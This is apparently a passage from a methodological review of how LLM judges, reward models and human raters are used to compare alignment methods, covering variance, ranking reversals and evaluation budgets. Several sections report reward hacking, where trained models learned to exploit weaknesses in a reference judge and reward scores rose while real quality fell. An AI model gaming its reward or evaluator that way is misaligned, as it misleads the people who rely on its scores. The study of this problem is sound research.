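Someone who used the Qwen 3B judge for both training and evaluation would report a gain of 34 points for a model that had become worse. When Wang trained with the correct answers as the reward instead, the accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model had no detectable gain. The judges are therefore not the only reason for the lack of improvement in the table, but they do account for the gap between acceptance and accuracy.

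Most alignment work involves answers that are hard to check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) therefore used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a separate reference judge. It labelled training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, only some of which reasoned before giving a score. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three language models. Both the training judge and the reference judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

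With non-reasoning judges, the training judge's scores climbed close to the maximum while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reference judge instead of giving better answers. One of these models also did extremely well on the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

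The reference judge was less independent than it seemed, because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning. When the researchers left out that stage, the models no longer scored well with the reference judge. GPT-4.1 is not fully unrelated to gpt-oss-120b either, since OpenAI developed both. Still, the exploit also worked with a different model, scoring format and prompts. A second judge is not enough protection unless someone also reads a sample of the outputs.

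### Reward models on the outputs of optimised models

Reward models trained on the same data can score the same answer differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the scores of ten reward models trained on one preference dataset had an average variance above 4 for the same answer. This figure probably overstates how much the models differ when comparing methods, because part of the variance may come from constant shifts in each model's scores, which cancel when the same model scores both methods.

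Reward models with different names may not be independent evaluators. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) finds that reward models give more similar scores when they share a base model or developer. Shared base models are also common. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used Llama 3 models as their base.

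*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO gave much worse results when the reward model came from a different lineage than the language model or had learned from different prompts. This is a good reason to train with a related reward model. The reward model that works best in training may therefore be a poor choice for evaluation.

A reward model can increasingly disagree with the model that labelled its training data as policy training proceeds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a large reward model, Skywork, label pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. The smaller model supplied the reward for several training methods. Under Dr.GRPO, the standard method in the comparison, its agreement with Skywork fell towards 50%, which is chance level.

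As judged by Skywork, Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%, while that of SignCert-PO, the paper's proposed method, peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO led by 39 percentage points at the end of training but by only about 6 when each method's best checkpoint was used. Both figures are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so a paper should state which one it reports.

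The same researchers then had Gemma 3 27B, an unrelated judge, score the final checkpoints. The figures are win rates against human-written summaries:

| Method | Skywork (labelled the training data) | Gemma 3 27B (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| UWO | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

Every win rate fell, but the order stayed the same. SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO grew from 13.0 to 18.6 points, so a special link with Skywork is unlikely to explain that lead. AdvPO's lead over BSPO shrank from 6.6 to 3.2 points. All five methods had the same indirect link to Skywork, which may be why the order held. Ono and colleagues had also chosen every method's settings by its Skywork win rate. This is easy to overlook, but it is a form of reuse, because an evaluator that picks the settings or the checkpoint has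 influenced the training even if it never supplied a reward.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The study trained language models to write stories, using Qwen3 judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave only a verdict. The reference evaluator was a larger verdict-only Qwen3 judge. The reasoning judges agreed with this evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight settings, the evaluator gave higher ratings to the models trained with verdict-only judges.

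Raychev and colleagues then had another judge compare the best outputs from two of these settings. It preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), which they call inconclusive. On the usual Elo scale, however, the reference evaluator's ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in the two settings, and the second judge's 95% interval, 41.7% to 63.1%, lies below both. The advantage may exist, but it appears much smaller with a different evaluator. The second judge was also a Qwen3 model, so this was only a partial test.

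The two studies of reasoning judges seem to disagree about whether judges that reason or judges that give only verdicts are better for training. In both, the judges that did better had the same format as the reference judge, which reasoned in Liu's study and gave only verdicts in Raychev's. Preferences shared with the reference judge could therefore explain both results, although neither study tested this.

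Comparisons with human evaluators are scarcer and mostly small. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four LLM judges preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning to its starting point in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, while the human majority preferred it in 50.7%. People also declared more ties, so this gap alone doesn't show over-optimisation. With ties excluded, the trained model won 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the LLM judges' majority verdicts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports similar win rates from GPT-4.1 (50%) and two human experts (51%). Over-optimisation is still a risk to check for, but these results don't justify assuming that every gain from reinforcement learning is false.

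### Comparing the gain with related and unrelated evaluators

To test whether an evaluator shares preferences with the training signal, researchers should first trace the origins of both. For each method, they should record the base model, who wrote the training answers, who labelled the preference pairs, which reward model was used in training, and which evaluator was used to choose the settings and the checkpoint. For each evaluator, they should record the developer, the base model and the sources of its post-training data. These records should go back at least two generations of models, since preferences can pass through an intermediate model.

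The next step is to choose several evaluators related to method B but not to method A, and several related to neither. The two groups should be about equally capable. Otherwise, a difference between them might only show that better judges prefer B. All of them score the same stored outputs, and the researcher calculates

overlap effect = B's average lead with related evaluators − B's average lead with unrelated evaluators

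Suppose B leads by 9 points with related judges and by 2 with unrelated ones. The overlap effect is 7 points, and the 2-point lead is the better estimate of B's advantage. Averaging all the judges would give a figure that depends mainly on how many related judges the researcher included.

The test needs many judges to detect a small overlap effect. In Anand's pairwise data, judges' disagreement about a system had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which implies about 4.7 for the gap between two systems. With three judges in each group and unlimited prompts, the standard error of the overlap effect is 4.7 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 3.8 points. The effect must then exceed 7.5 points to be significant, or nearly 11 if the researcher must estimate the spread from the same six judges. Three judges per group are enough to detect a bonus like the one for SFT students, but detecting a 3-point bonus like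 the one for DPO would take around 20 per group.

If B's training data came from a single model, a more direct test is to train B again on data from a different model family. If the first family's judges then stop favouring B and the second family's judges start to, overlap is the likely cause. This requires another training run, but each judge serves as its own control, so differences in the judges' general preferences matter less.

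A less demanding test for leakage varies the amount of training data. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude. Leakage should have made Claude judges favour the models more as the amount of data grew. The researchers compared each suspect judge with a control judge and found no bias towards its own family or the source of the data. They counted a source effect only if it appeared in both models, so they could have missed a small bias. Still, the result shows that overlap between the judge and the source of the training data does not always raise scores measurably.

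### When the ancestry is undisclosed

Developers of commercial models seldom reveal their training data, so many evaluators can't be placed in either group. Researchers should label these evaluators "unknown" and report them separately, because counting them as unrelated would hide the overlap that the test is meant to detect.

Models' behaviour can suggest whether they share preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Models from the same company or with the same architecture do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which is a strong reason not to treat them as independent judges. But accurate models also tend to share more errors, so a pair should be compared with other pairs of similar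 accuracy. A low rate of shared errors is weaker evidence, because two models can differ in what they know and still prefer the same style.

A varied panel helps, but as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, hiring judges from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

Researchers can at least see how much the unknowns matter by recalculating the gain without each model family in turn. If B stays ahead by a similar margin every time, no single family is responsible for its lead. If the lead depends on one family whose training data are secret, researchers should name that family when they report the lead. For stronger evidence, they can use tests with known answers, or human raters whose votes did not help train either method.

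## Checking whether the ranking reverses when the evaluator changes

Evaluators can disagree about how far method B leads method A but still agree that B is better. Suppose three evaluators put B's lead at 1, 5 and 9 points. All three would choose B. If the leads were −3, 1 and 5 points, the variance between evaluators would be the same, but the choice would depend on who did the scoring. The second pattern is a sign-changing interaction. A variance component alone can't distinguish the two patterns, because it doesn't measure the average gap.

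In practice, the gap between two models can vary widely across judges without changing sign. *CyclicJudge* also used MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.2 with four of the five judges, by between 0.16 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 1.45 (Claude itself). Claude led by 0.29 even with the GPT judge. The order reversed only with Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest model of the five, where GPT led by 0.18.

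### The chance that a new evaluator reverses a gap

Let d be B's true lead, averaged over the whole evaluator population. With unlimited prompts, a particular evaluator would measure

gap = d + (evaluator's leaning towards B) − (evaluator's leaning towards A)

Each leaning is a method-by-evaluator effect with variance σ²(me). If the two are independent, their difference has variance 2σ²(me). If they are also normally distributed, the chance that a newly drawn evaluator puts A ahead is

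P(reversal) = Φ(−d / √(2σ²(me)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With the interaction variance of 27 from the earlier worked example, the chance of a reversal is 39% for a gap of 2 points, 7% for 11 points and 4% for 13 points.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how likely a new judge is to reverse a published gain. In Anand's pairwise data, the gap between two systems varied between judges with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If the gap between alignment methods varied as much, a new judge would have a 9% chance of reversing SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. If the variance were a quarter as large, the chance would be 0.3%.

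The formula leaves out prompt error, so it understates how often an evaluator with a limited set of prompts will reverse a gap. It also treats d as known, but researchers have only an estimate, so they should repeat the calculation for both ends of its confidence interval.

The two leanings are probably not independent for sibling checkpoints, which share much of their style. If the leanings have a correlation of r, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(me)(1 − r). Raising r from 0 to 0.75 lowers the chance of reversing the 2-point gap from 39% to 29%, and the 11-point gap from 7% to 0.1%. Researchers can avoid assuming a value for r by calculating the variance of the gap directly from the evaluators' individual gaps.

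The evaluators must also be independent draws from the population. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from repeated runs of one small judge, Qwen3 1.7B. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five, because the votes mostly repeated the same errors. Panels of different models also gained less than independence would predict. If a panel's judges share leanings, the estimate of σ²(me) will be too low for a judge without those leanings.

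Counting the evaluators who reverse the order avoids assuming a normal distribution. If none of five randomly drawn evaluators reverses it, up to 45% of the population could still do so, at 95% confidence. The limit is 26% with ten evaluators and 14% with twenty. Unanimity in a small panel is therefore weak evidence that reversals are rare in the population.

### One judge against four

On MT-Bench, the five judges in *CyclicJudge* gave these average scores to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2:

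| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |

Four of the five judges agree closely, and the fifth reverses the ranking because it prefers its own answers. Gemini also judged its own answers, but it gave itself no bigger lead than Llama did.

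The normal-distribution formula works badly here because one judge has a specific bias, which doesn't behave like a random draw from a bell curve. Across all the judges, the average lead is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.28, which implies a 45% chance of reversal. Without the GPT judge, the average is 0.16 and the standard deviation about 0.03, so the chance is practically zero. Anyone who calculates a reversal probability should first look at the lead under each judge.

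Gemini, GPT and Claude each came first with at least one judge. The averages already cover ten answers per question, and collecting more answers doesn't make a single judge more likely to pick the model the panel ranks first.

Changing the judge also changes the order below first place. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The τ between each judge's ranking and the panel's ranged from 0.2 for Qwen, which reversed four of the ten pairs, to 1.0 for Gemini.

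### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

The panel's average in that study is only a consensus among language models. Han and Kim (2026) compared judges with people instead in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering nine systems and 33 pairings, in which a user had voted for one of two answers. Five judges from three companies judged the same answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

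They predicted before the study that the rankings would be stable, with a median τ above 0.8 between the judges and the voters. The actual median was 0.67.

| Judge | τ with human ranking | System pairs reversed, out of 36 | Correct conclusions on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
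| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs for which the human votes clearly favoured one system. A judge's preference counts as a conclusion only if it was statistically significant, and the conclusion is correct if it matches the voters' preference. Luna's preference was significant for 14 of these pairs, and its accuracy on them was no better than chance.

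When researchers have no human labels, they often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. But all of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna and either of the other judges agreed on only eight of the 23 pairs, of which they got seven right, and the other 15 were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right on the same 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so combining them did not improve accuracy.

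A researcher without human votes can't tell which of these situations applies, because agreement between two good judges looks the same as agreement between a good judge and a bad one. Disagreement is more useful because it means at least one judge is unreliable for the comparison.

Collecting more verdicts from a poorly matched judge did not make it reliably match the voters' preference. Luna still failed to match it reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs with the largest samples, which had up to 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to do so on 22 pairs, while the voters themselves needed at least 50 votes on eight pairs.

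With nine systems, the rankings alone can't establish that these reversals reflect bias. Each judge's τ was within the range that random errors could produce, given how often that judge disagreed with the voters. The judges' scores for particular companies are stronger evidence. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, while Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored them 0.104 lower. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

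Each comparison had only one human vote, which limits what we can learn from individual disagreements. All three low-cost judges contradicted the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where each expressed a preference. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but a voter who had unusual taste or wasn't paying attention would also make every competent judge appear wrong at once. All three judges were wrong together on only one of the 23 clear pairs, where unusual votes average out, so such votes probably explain much of the overlap. Several votes per comparison would have distinguished shared bias from unusual votes.

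The votes also measure what Arena users like, which may differ from what is correct. The two larger Claude judges agreed with users less than Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to accuracy, but the study didn't test this. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

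### Why reliable judges can still get the order wrong

Anand's six current judges had single-evaluator ceilings of about 0.80 to 0.93, which seems hard to reconcile with a τ of 0.17. This is partly because a reliability coefficient is an average over a panel, so it can be high even if an occasional judge is far off. Excluding Luna raises the median τ in Han and Kim's study from 0.67 to 0.78. Their nine systems were also closer in quality than Anand's 42.

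More importantly, agreement among judges can include a leaning that people don't share. Suppose a judge's score for a method is the sum of three parts: quality as people see it, with variance q; a leaning common to all LLM judges, with variance s; and the judge's own leaning, with variance i. If the three are independent and there is no other error, then

reliability of one judge = (q + s) / (q + s + i)

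correlation of one judge with people = √(q / (q + s + i))

With q at 0.6, s at 0.4 and i at 0.1, one judge has a reliability of 0.91 and a correlation with people of 0.74. Adding judges shrinks only i. With a very large panel, the reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with people can't exceed √0.6, or 0.77, because the judges' shared leaning, s, counts as signal in the reliability formula but as error in the correlation formula.

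A more varied panel helps only if the variety brings it closer to human judgment. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the number of independent dimensions in the judges' scores barely predicted their agreement with people (a correlation of 0.12 across 40 judges). A reversal probability calculated from LLM judges therefore gives the chance that another LLM judge would reverse the ranking, and it can be near zero even when most people would prefer the other method.

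### Alignment methods under simulated and human preferences

The best-known evidence that rankings of alignment methods are stable comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for developing them with cheap simulated feedback. Its 13 simulated annotators were language models with different prompts. The researchers trained models with methods such as PPO on simulated preferences and had the simulated annotators evaluate them, then repeated the process with human preferences and evaluators. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98.

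This is good evidence that the simulation worked, but it doesn't isolate the evaluator, because the training feedback changed too. The comparison also included models that the researchers had not trained, from a raw base model to GPT-4, which almost any evaluator could put in order. Without them, the correlation was 0.94. These are the win rates for the methods with both results:

| Method | Simulated | Human |
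|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by a reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on such chosen answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, although the gaps differ. SFT led further SFT by 0.1 points in simulation and by 6.4 with people. In one of the two reversals elsewhere in the results, a larger SFT model trained on 52,000 examples beat the smaller one by 2.5 points in simulation but lost to it by 3.6 with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so either result could be due to chance.

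In a second experiment in *AlpacaFarm*, however, the researchers replaced the 13 annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, which matched the human majority on 65% of comparisons, about as often as another person did (66%). Choosing the best of 1,024 answers then appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The single prompt gave unusually consistent feedback, so training against it showed none of the over-optimisation that occurred with human preferences. An evaluator can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still produce the wrong ranking of methods.

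### Recent comparisons with several evaluators

Rankings tend to hold when the evaluator changes if the trained models differ a lot. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with nine combinations of learning rate and β, then had Qwen3-Next and Gemma 4 judge the same responses. The judges' rankings of the nine versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 at four model sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

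This is useful because the versions share a base model, data and algorithm, as sibling checkpoints do. However, bad settings can make a model much worse. In a slightly larger set of 4-billion-parameter models, the best version would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation between the judges was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart.

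Other studies find that the winner stays the same while the size of the gain varies. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares a reinforcement learning method, GRPO, with a personalised version, using two judges and three wordings of the judging prompt. The personalised version won more than half of the comparisons in all 12 results. Its win rate ranged from 67.3% to 75.0% on the Goodreads dataset, and from 50.1%, effectively a tie, to 56.0% on the KGRec dataset.

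*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tests methods that adjust a model's internal activations instead of retraining it. The main method scored +15.25% with DeepSeek as judge and +15.42% with GPT-4o. The paper's proposed correction improved on simple steering for all four types tested when DeepSeek was the judge, but for only three when GPT-4o was. Both judges evaluated only 50 questions, so the exception may be noise.

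The leading method can also be stable while the order below it changes. In *TokenRatio* (2026), the two proposed methods came first with both judges on 200 dialogue prompts. DPO led SFT by 87.5 to 86.5 with DeepSeek-V3 but trailed it by 86.2 to 91.5 with Llama 3 70B. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, so the first gap is negligible and the second is suggestive at most. It is safest to conclude that neither judge's scores distinguish DPO from SFT.

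### When people and judges choose different methods

A judge's agreement with people doesn't necessarily confirm its ranking of methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO with Llama 3.1 70B as the only judge. Human annotators then reviewed 1,920 responses and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of proactivity verdicts (whether a response that refuses a request offers a constructive alternative).

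These figures do limit how wrong a ranking could be. If 98.4% agreement held for every method, using people instead of the judge could change each method's safety rate by at most 1.6 points, and the gap between two methods by at most 3.2. For proactivity, the limit on the gap is about 30 points. Disagreements would rarely all favor reversing the order, but only human ratings broken down by method could rule that out.

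Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, collected human ratings of each method. Their main proposal, HDPO, adds a term to DPO that favours answers resembling the ones people give in similar conversations. Another method, Bucket-SFT, gives each type of conversation equal weight in fine-tuning. Four people rated the English outputs for 100 prompts, and two LLM judges rated outputs from the same methods. Averaging the judges' overall scores across the four base models gives:

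| Method | People, 1–5 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0–100 | Qwen3 30B, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDPO | 4.81 | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.72 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| Standard SFT | 4.50 | 72.6 | 77.1 |
| Base model | 3.75 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 67.2 | 71.6 |

People put HDPO first, but both judges put it behind the two SFT methods. People also rated DPO below the untrained base model, while both judges rated it well above. HDPO's lead over Bucket-SFT in the human ratings is only 0.09, too small to settle first place, but the disagreement about DPO is substantial.

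The two judges' rankings sometimes differed just as sharply. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B in Chinese, HDPO came first with the Llama judge, at 83.3, and last with the Qwen judge, at 59.8. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, however, HDPO came first with both judges in both languages. The ranking therefore depends on the base model as well as the judge.

Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that the judges prefer a familiar assistant style or answers close to the single reference. Different instructions may also have contributed, because the people rated five criteria and the judges rated eight. A fair test would give both groups the same outputs and rubric.

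Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, came closer to such a test. They trained models with DPO after using different strategies to decide which comparisons people should label. Thirteen people and DeepSeek then ranked the models' answers to the same 96 requests, using the same criteria. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

| Training labels | People | DeepSeek |
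|---|---|---|
| WAPA, the proposed strategy | 2.30 | 2.47 |
| Correct labels for every comparison | 2.31 | 2.55 |
| Labels where the model was most uncertain | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| Labels chosen at random | 2.75 | 2.42 |

People ranked random selection last and DeepSeek ranked it first, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because DeepSeek barely distinguished between the methods. If every ranking were random, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.19 with 96 requests. People preferred WAPA to random selection by 0.45, more than twice that, while DeepSeek preferred random selection by only 0.05. When Ding and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, DeepSeek chose a different winner for 42 of the 96 requests.

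The human ranking is not very reliable either. On the 20 requests with more than one rater, people agreed on the order of two answers 48.4% of the time, no better than chance. The results suggest that people slightly favoured WAPA, while DeepSeek's judgments showed no clear favourite.

### A procedure for checking the order

A change in rank is therefore not enough to establish a reversal. The following steps distinguish a real reversal from a tie in which the order changed by chance. Researchers should carry them out separately for human raters, LLM judges and reward models.

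The first step is to report a signed gap for each evaluator, which is A's score minus B's, averaged over all prompts. A bootstrap that resamples the prompts gives each gap a confidence interval. If the claim is about methods, the bootstrap should also resample training runs.

A standard interaction test can't show that the ranking reverses, because it can be significant when all evaluators prefer B by different amounts. To show a reversal, the confidence interval for B's advantage over A must lie entirely above zero for at least one evaluator and entirely below zero for another. These intervals must be wider than usual because more evaluators mean more chances of a false alarm. For five evaluators, 98% intervals are wide enough. If none of the five truly prefers A, each interval has at most a 1% chance of falling entirely below zero, so the chance of a false reversal is at most 5%, even if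 the evaluators' errors are correlated.

On MT-Bench, combining the published margins for Gemini and GPT gives a 98% interval for Gemini's lead of −0.67 to −0.27 with the GPT judge, 0.01 to 0.33 with the Llama judge, and 0.02 to 0.32 with the Gemini judge. This reversal passes the test narrowly, because the Llama and Gemini judges' intervals lie just above zero.

**3. Leaving out one evaluator at a time.** This check recalculates the average gap and the ranking without each evaluator in turn. Gemini's average lead is 0.16 without the GPT judge, but within 0.02 of zero if any other judge is left out. Judges from the same family should also be left out together.

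**4. Models should share a rank if their order is unresolved.** A claim about evaluators in general needs an interval based on how much the gap between the models varies across evaluators. Across five judges, Gemini's average lead is 0.03, with a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.39. Because the interval includes zero, the two models should share a rank, with a note that the GPT judge reversed the order.

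Ties make a numbered ranking of several methods misleading. Method A may be tied with B, and B with C, even though C clearly beats A. A table of pairwise results avoids forcing these methods into an order. To claim that two tied methods are equally good, researchers need to choose the smallest difference that matters before collecting scores, then show that the whole interval for the difference between the methods stays below that threshold in either direction.

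## Dividing a budget among evaluators, prompts and human labels

More data may separate two methods that share a rank, but only if the researcher spends the budget on reducing the main source of error. Pilot data can show whether that requires more prompts or more judges, and human labels can correct for a preference that all the judges share.

### Choosing a design from pilot data

A D-study starts from the variance components of a pilot. The researcher puts them into the error formula, tries different numbers of prompts, judges and repeats, and picks the design with the smallest error for the money. Anand's MT-Bench components, listed earlier, imply these figures for 120 judge calls per system:

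| Prompts × judges × repeats | Error variance | MDD on a 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 120 × 1 × 1 | 0.035 | 0.52 |
| 60 × 2 × 1 | 0.023 | 0.42 |
| 40 × 3 × 1 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 30 × 4 × 1 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 12 × 10 × 1 | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| 10 × 4 × 3 | 0.044 | 0.58 |

Anand reports that the best design at this budget is 30 prompts by 4 judges, with one run. A new prompt uses as much of the budget as a repeat run but reduces more of the error. A single run was best at every budget Anand examined.

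With one run, the total number of calls fixes the last two terms of the error formula. The other two are smallest when

prompts / judges = σ²(method × prompt) / σ²(method × judge)

For MT-Bench, the optimal ratio of prompts to judges is about 10. Anand's optima for larger budgets stay close to that ratio, with 60 prompts and 6 judges for 360 calls, and 108 prompts and 10 judges for 1,080 calls. Judges disagreed more about the systems on the screened prompts, so the ratio there is about 3, and the optimum for 120 calls is 20 prompts and 6 judges.

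Precision improves slowly because the budget has to cover both prompts and judges. Increasing the number of calls ninefold, from 120 to 1,080, lowers the MDD by slightly less than half, from 0.39 to 0.21. A gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench's own scale, which is 0.11 on this one, would still be undetectable.

These optima assume the nine-judge panel, which includes weak and outdated judges. If the higher ceiling for the six current judges comes entirely from less disagreement, the system × judge variance is about 0.011 instead of 0.029. The best ratio is then about 26, and 60 prompts by 2 judges beats 30 by 4. A wrong guess makes little difference, since the MDD for 60 × 2 in the table is only 6% above the best design's.

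This tolerance matters because pilots are imprecise. In Messing's study of political ideology, a pilot costing $16 pointed to the same design choices as the full $75 run. It predicted the error variance to within 5.8% for pairwise scoring but greatly underestimated it for ratings. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a pilot using newly collected data would probably do somewhat worse.

A pilot is harder for alignment methods because it must estimate how much judges disagree about only a few methods. With two methods and five judges, a 95% interval for the variance of that disagreement runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, even with unlimited prompts. The best number of judges depends on the square root of this variance, so the recommended number could be off by a factor of almost three. It is therefore sensible to include more judges in the pilot than the main study is likely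 to use.

Messing also compared 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark. In the baseline design, one judge gave one verdict on each of 141 items, using one wording of the judging prompt. Using three judges and three wordings lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges cost 120 times as much as the baseline and lowered the standard error by only another 3%. Like Messing's other figures, these are for an average rate, so extra judges may help less in a comparison of methods.

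Neither study's calculation includes training runs. If a pilot shows that two runs of the same method differ by more than the MDD, the next expense should be another training run. When an agent takes hours to produce each answer, having several judges score it costs little by comparison, so the best design shifts towards more judges per answer.

### Rotating the judges

In a crossed design, every extra judge adds a full set of calls. *CyclicJudge* keeps the cost of a single judge by giving each answer to one member of the panel and rotating through the members in turn (round-robin assignment). The underlying model, for one system at a time, is

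score = panel average + prompt effect + answer effect + judge offset + residual

As before, the judge offsets are fixed and sum to zero across the panel of K judges. The answer effect is the variation between a system's answers to the same prompt, and the residual contains everything else, including the interactions.

Suppose the researcher can afford c judge calls on each of n prompts. Prompt variance is the same however the calls are assigned, so it can be left out. If all K judges score every answer, their offsets cancel, but the money buys only c/K answers per prompt:

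[K × σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] / (n × c)

If a randomly chosen judge scores each answer, the money buys c answers, but some judges come up more often than others and their offsets add error:

[σ²(answer) + σ²(offset) + σ²(residual)] / (n × c)

Round-robin assignment also buys c answers, and every judge appears equally often, so the offsets cancel:

[σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] / (n × c)

Rotating the judges works even with one call per prompt, because the rotation can continue from one prompt to the next. With 80 prompts and five judges, each judge scores 16 prompts. The researcher should shuffle the prompts first, so that no judge receives mostly one kind.

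For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the answer, offset and residual variances were 0.076, 0.339 and 0.564. The numerators are therefore 0.944 with all judges, 0.979 with random judges and 0.640 with round-robin judges. Round-robin assignment cuts the non-prompt variance by about 35% compared with random assignment, at no extra cost.

Rotation reduces the variance by a smaller proportion when the claim is about prompts in general. The prompt variance of 0.634, divided by 80 questions, contributes 0.0079 to the variance of the average score. With five calls per question, rotation lowers the rest from 0.0024 to 0.0016, so the total falls by only 8%.

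*CyclicJudge* also measures how often each approach puts a different model first than the full panel does:

| Assignment | Different leader, 5 calls per prompt | Different leader, 50 calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | About 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Round-robin | 20% | 0.2% |

Extra calls to a single judge don't help here, because its own offsets never average out. However, many of these flips probably just swap the panel's top two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which are practically tied, so a different leader is not necessarily a worse one. On MindEval, where the leader was clearer, a single judge chose a different leader than the panel did 20% of the time, and all three multi-judge approaches matched the panel every time at five calls per prompt.

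Most of the offset variance comes from the judges' general severity, which cancels in a comparison if the same judge scores both models' answers to a prompt. The offset variances are 0.435 for Gemini and 0.339 for GPT, a total of 0.774. The variance of the judges' offsets for the gap between the two models, calculated from their average scores, is only 0.064.

Rotation therefore matters much less once the judges are matched. Switching from random to round-robin assignment cuts the non-prompt variance of the gap by about 37% if judges are drawn separately for the two models, but by only about 5% if the same judge scores both models' answers to each prompt. Rotation is still worth doing because it costs nothing, but matching the judges is more important.

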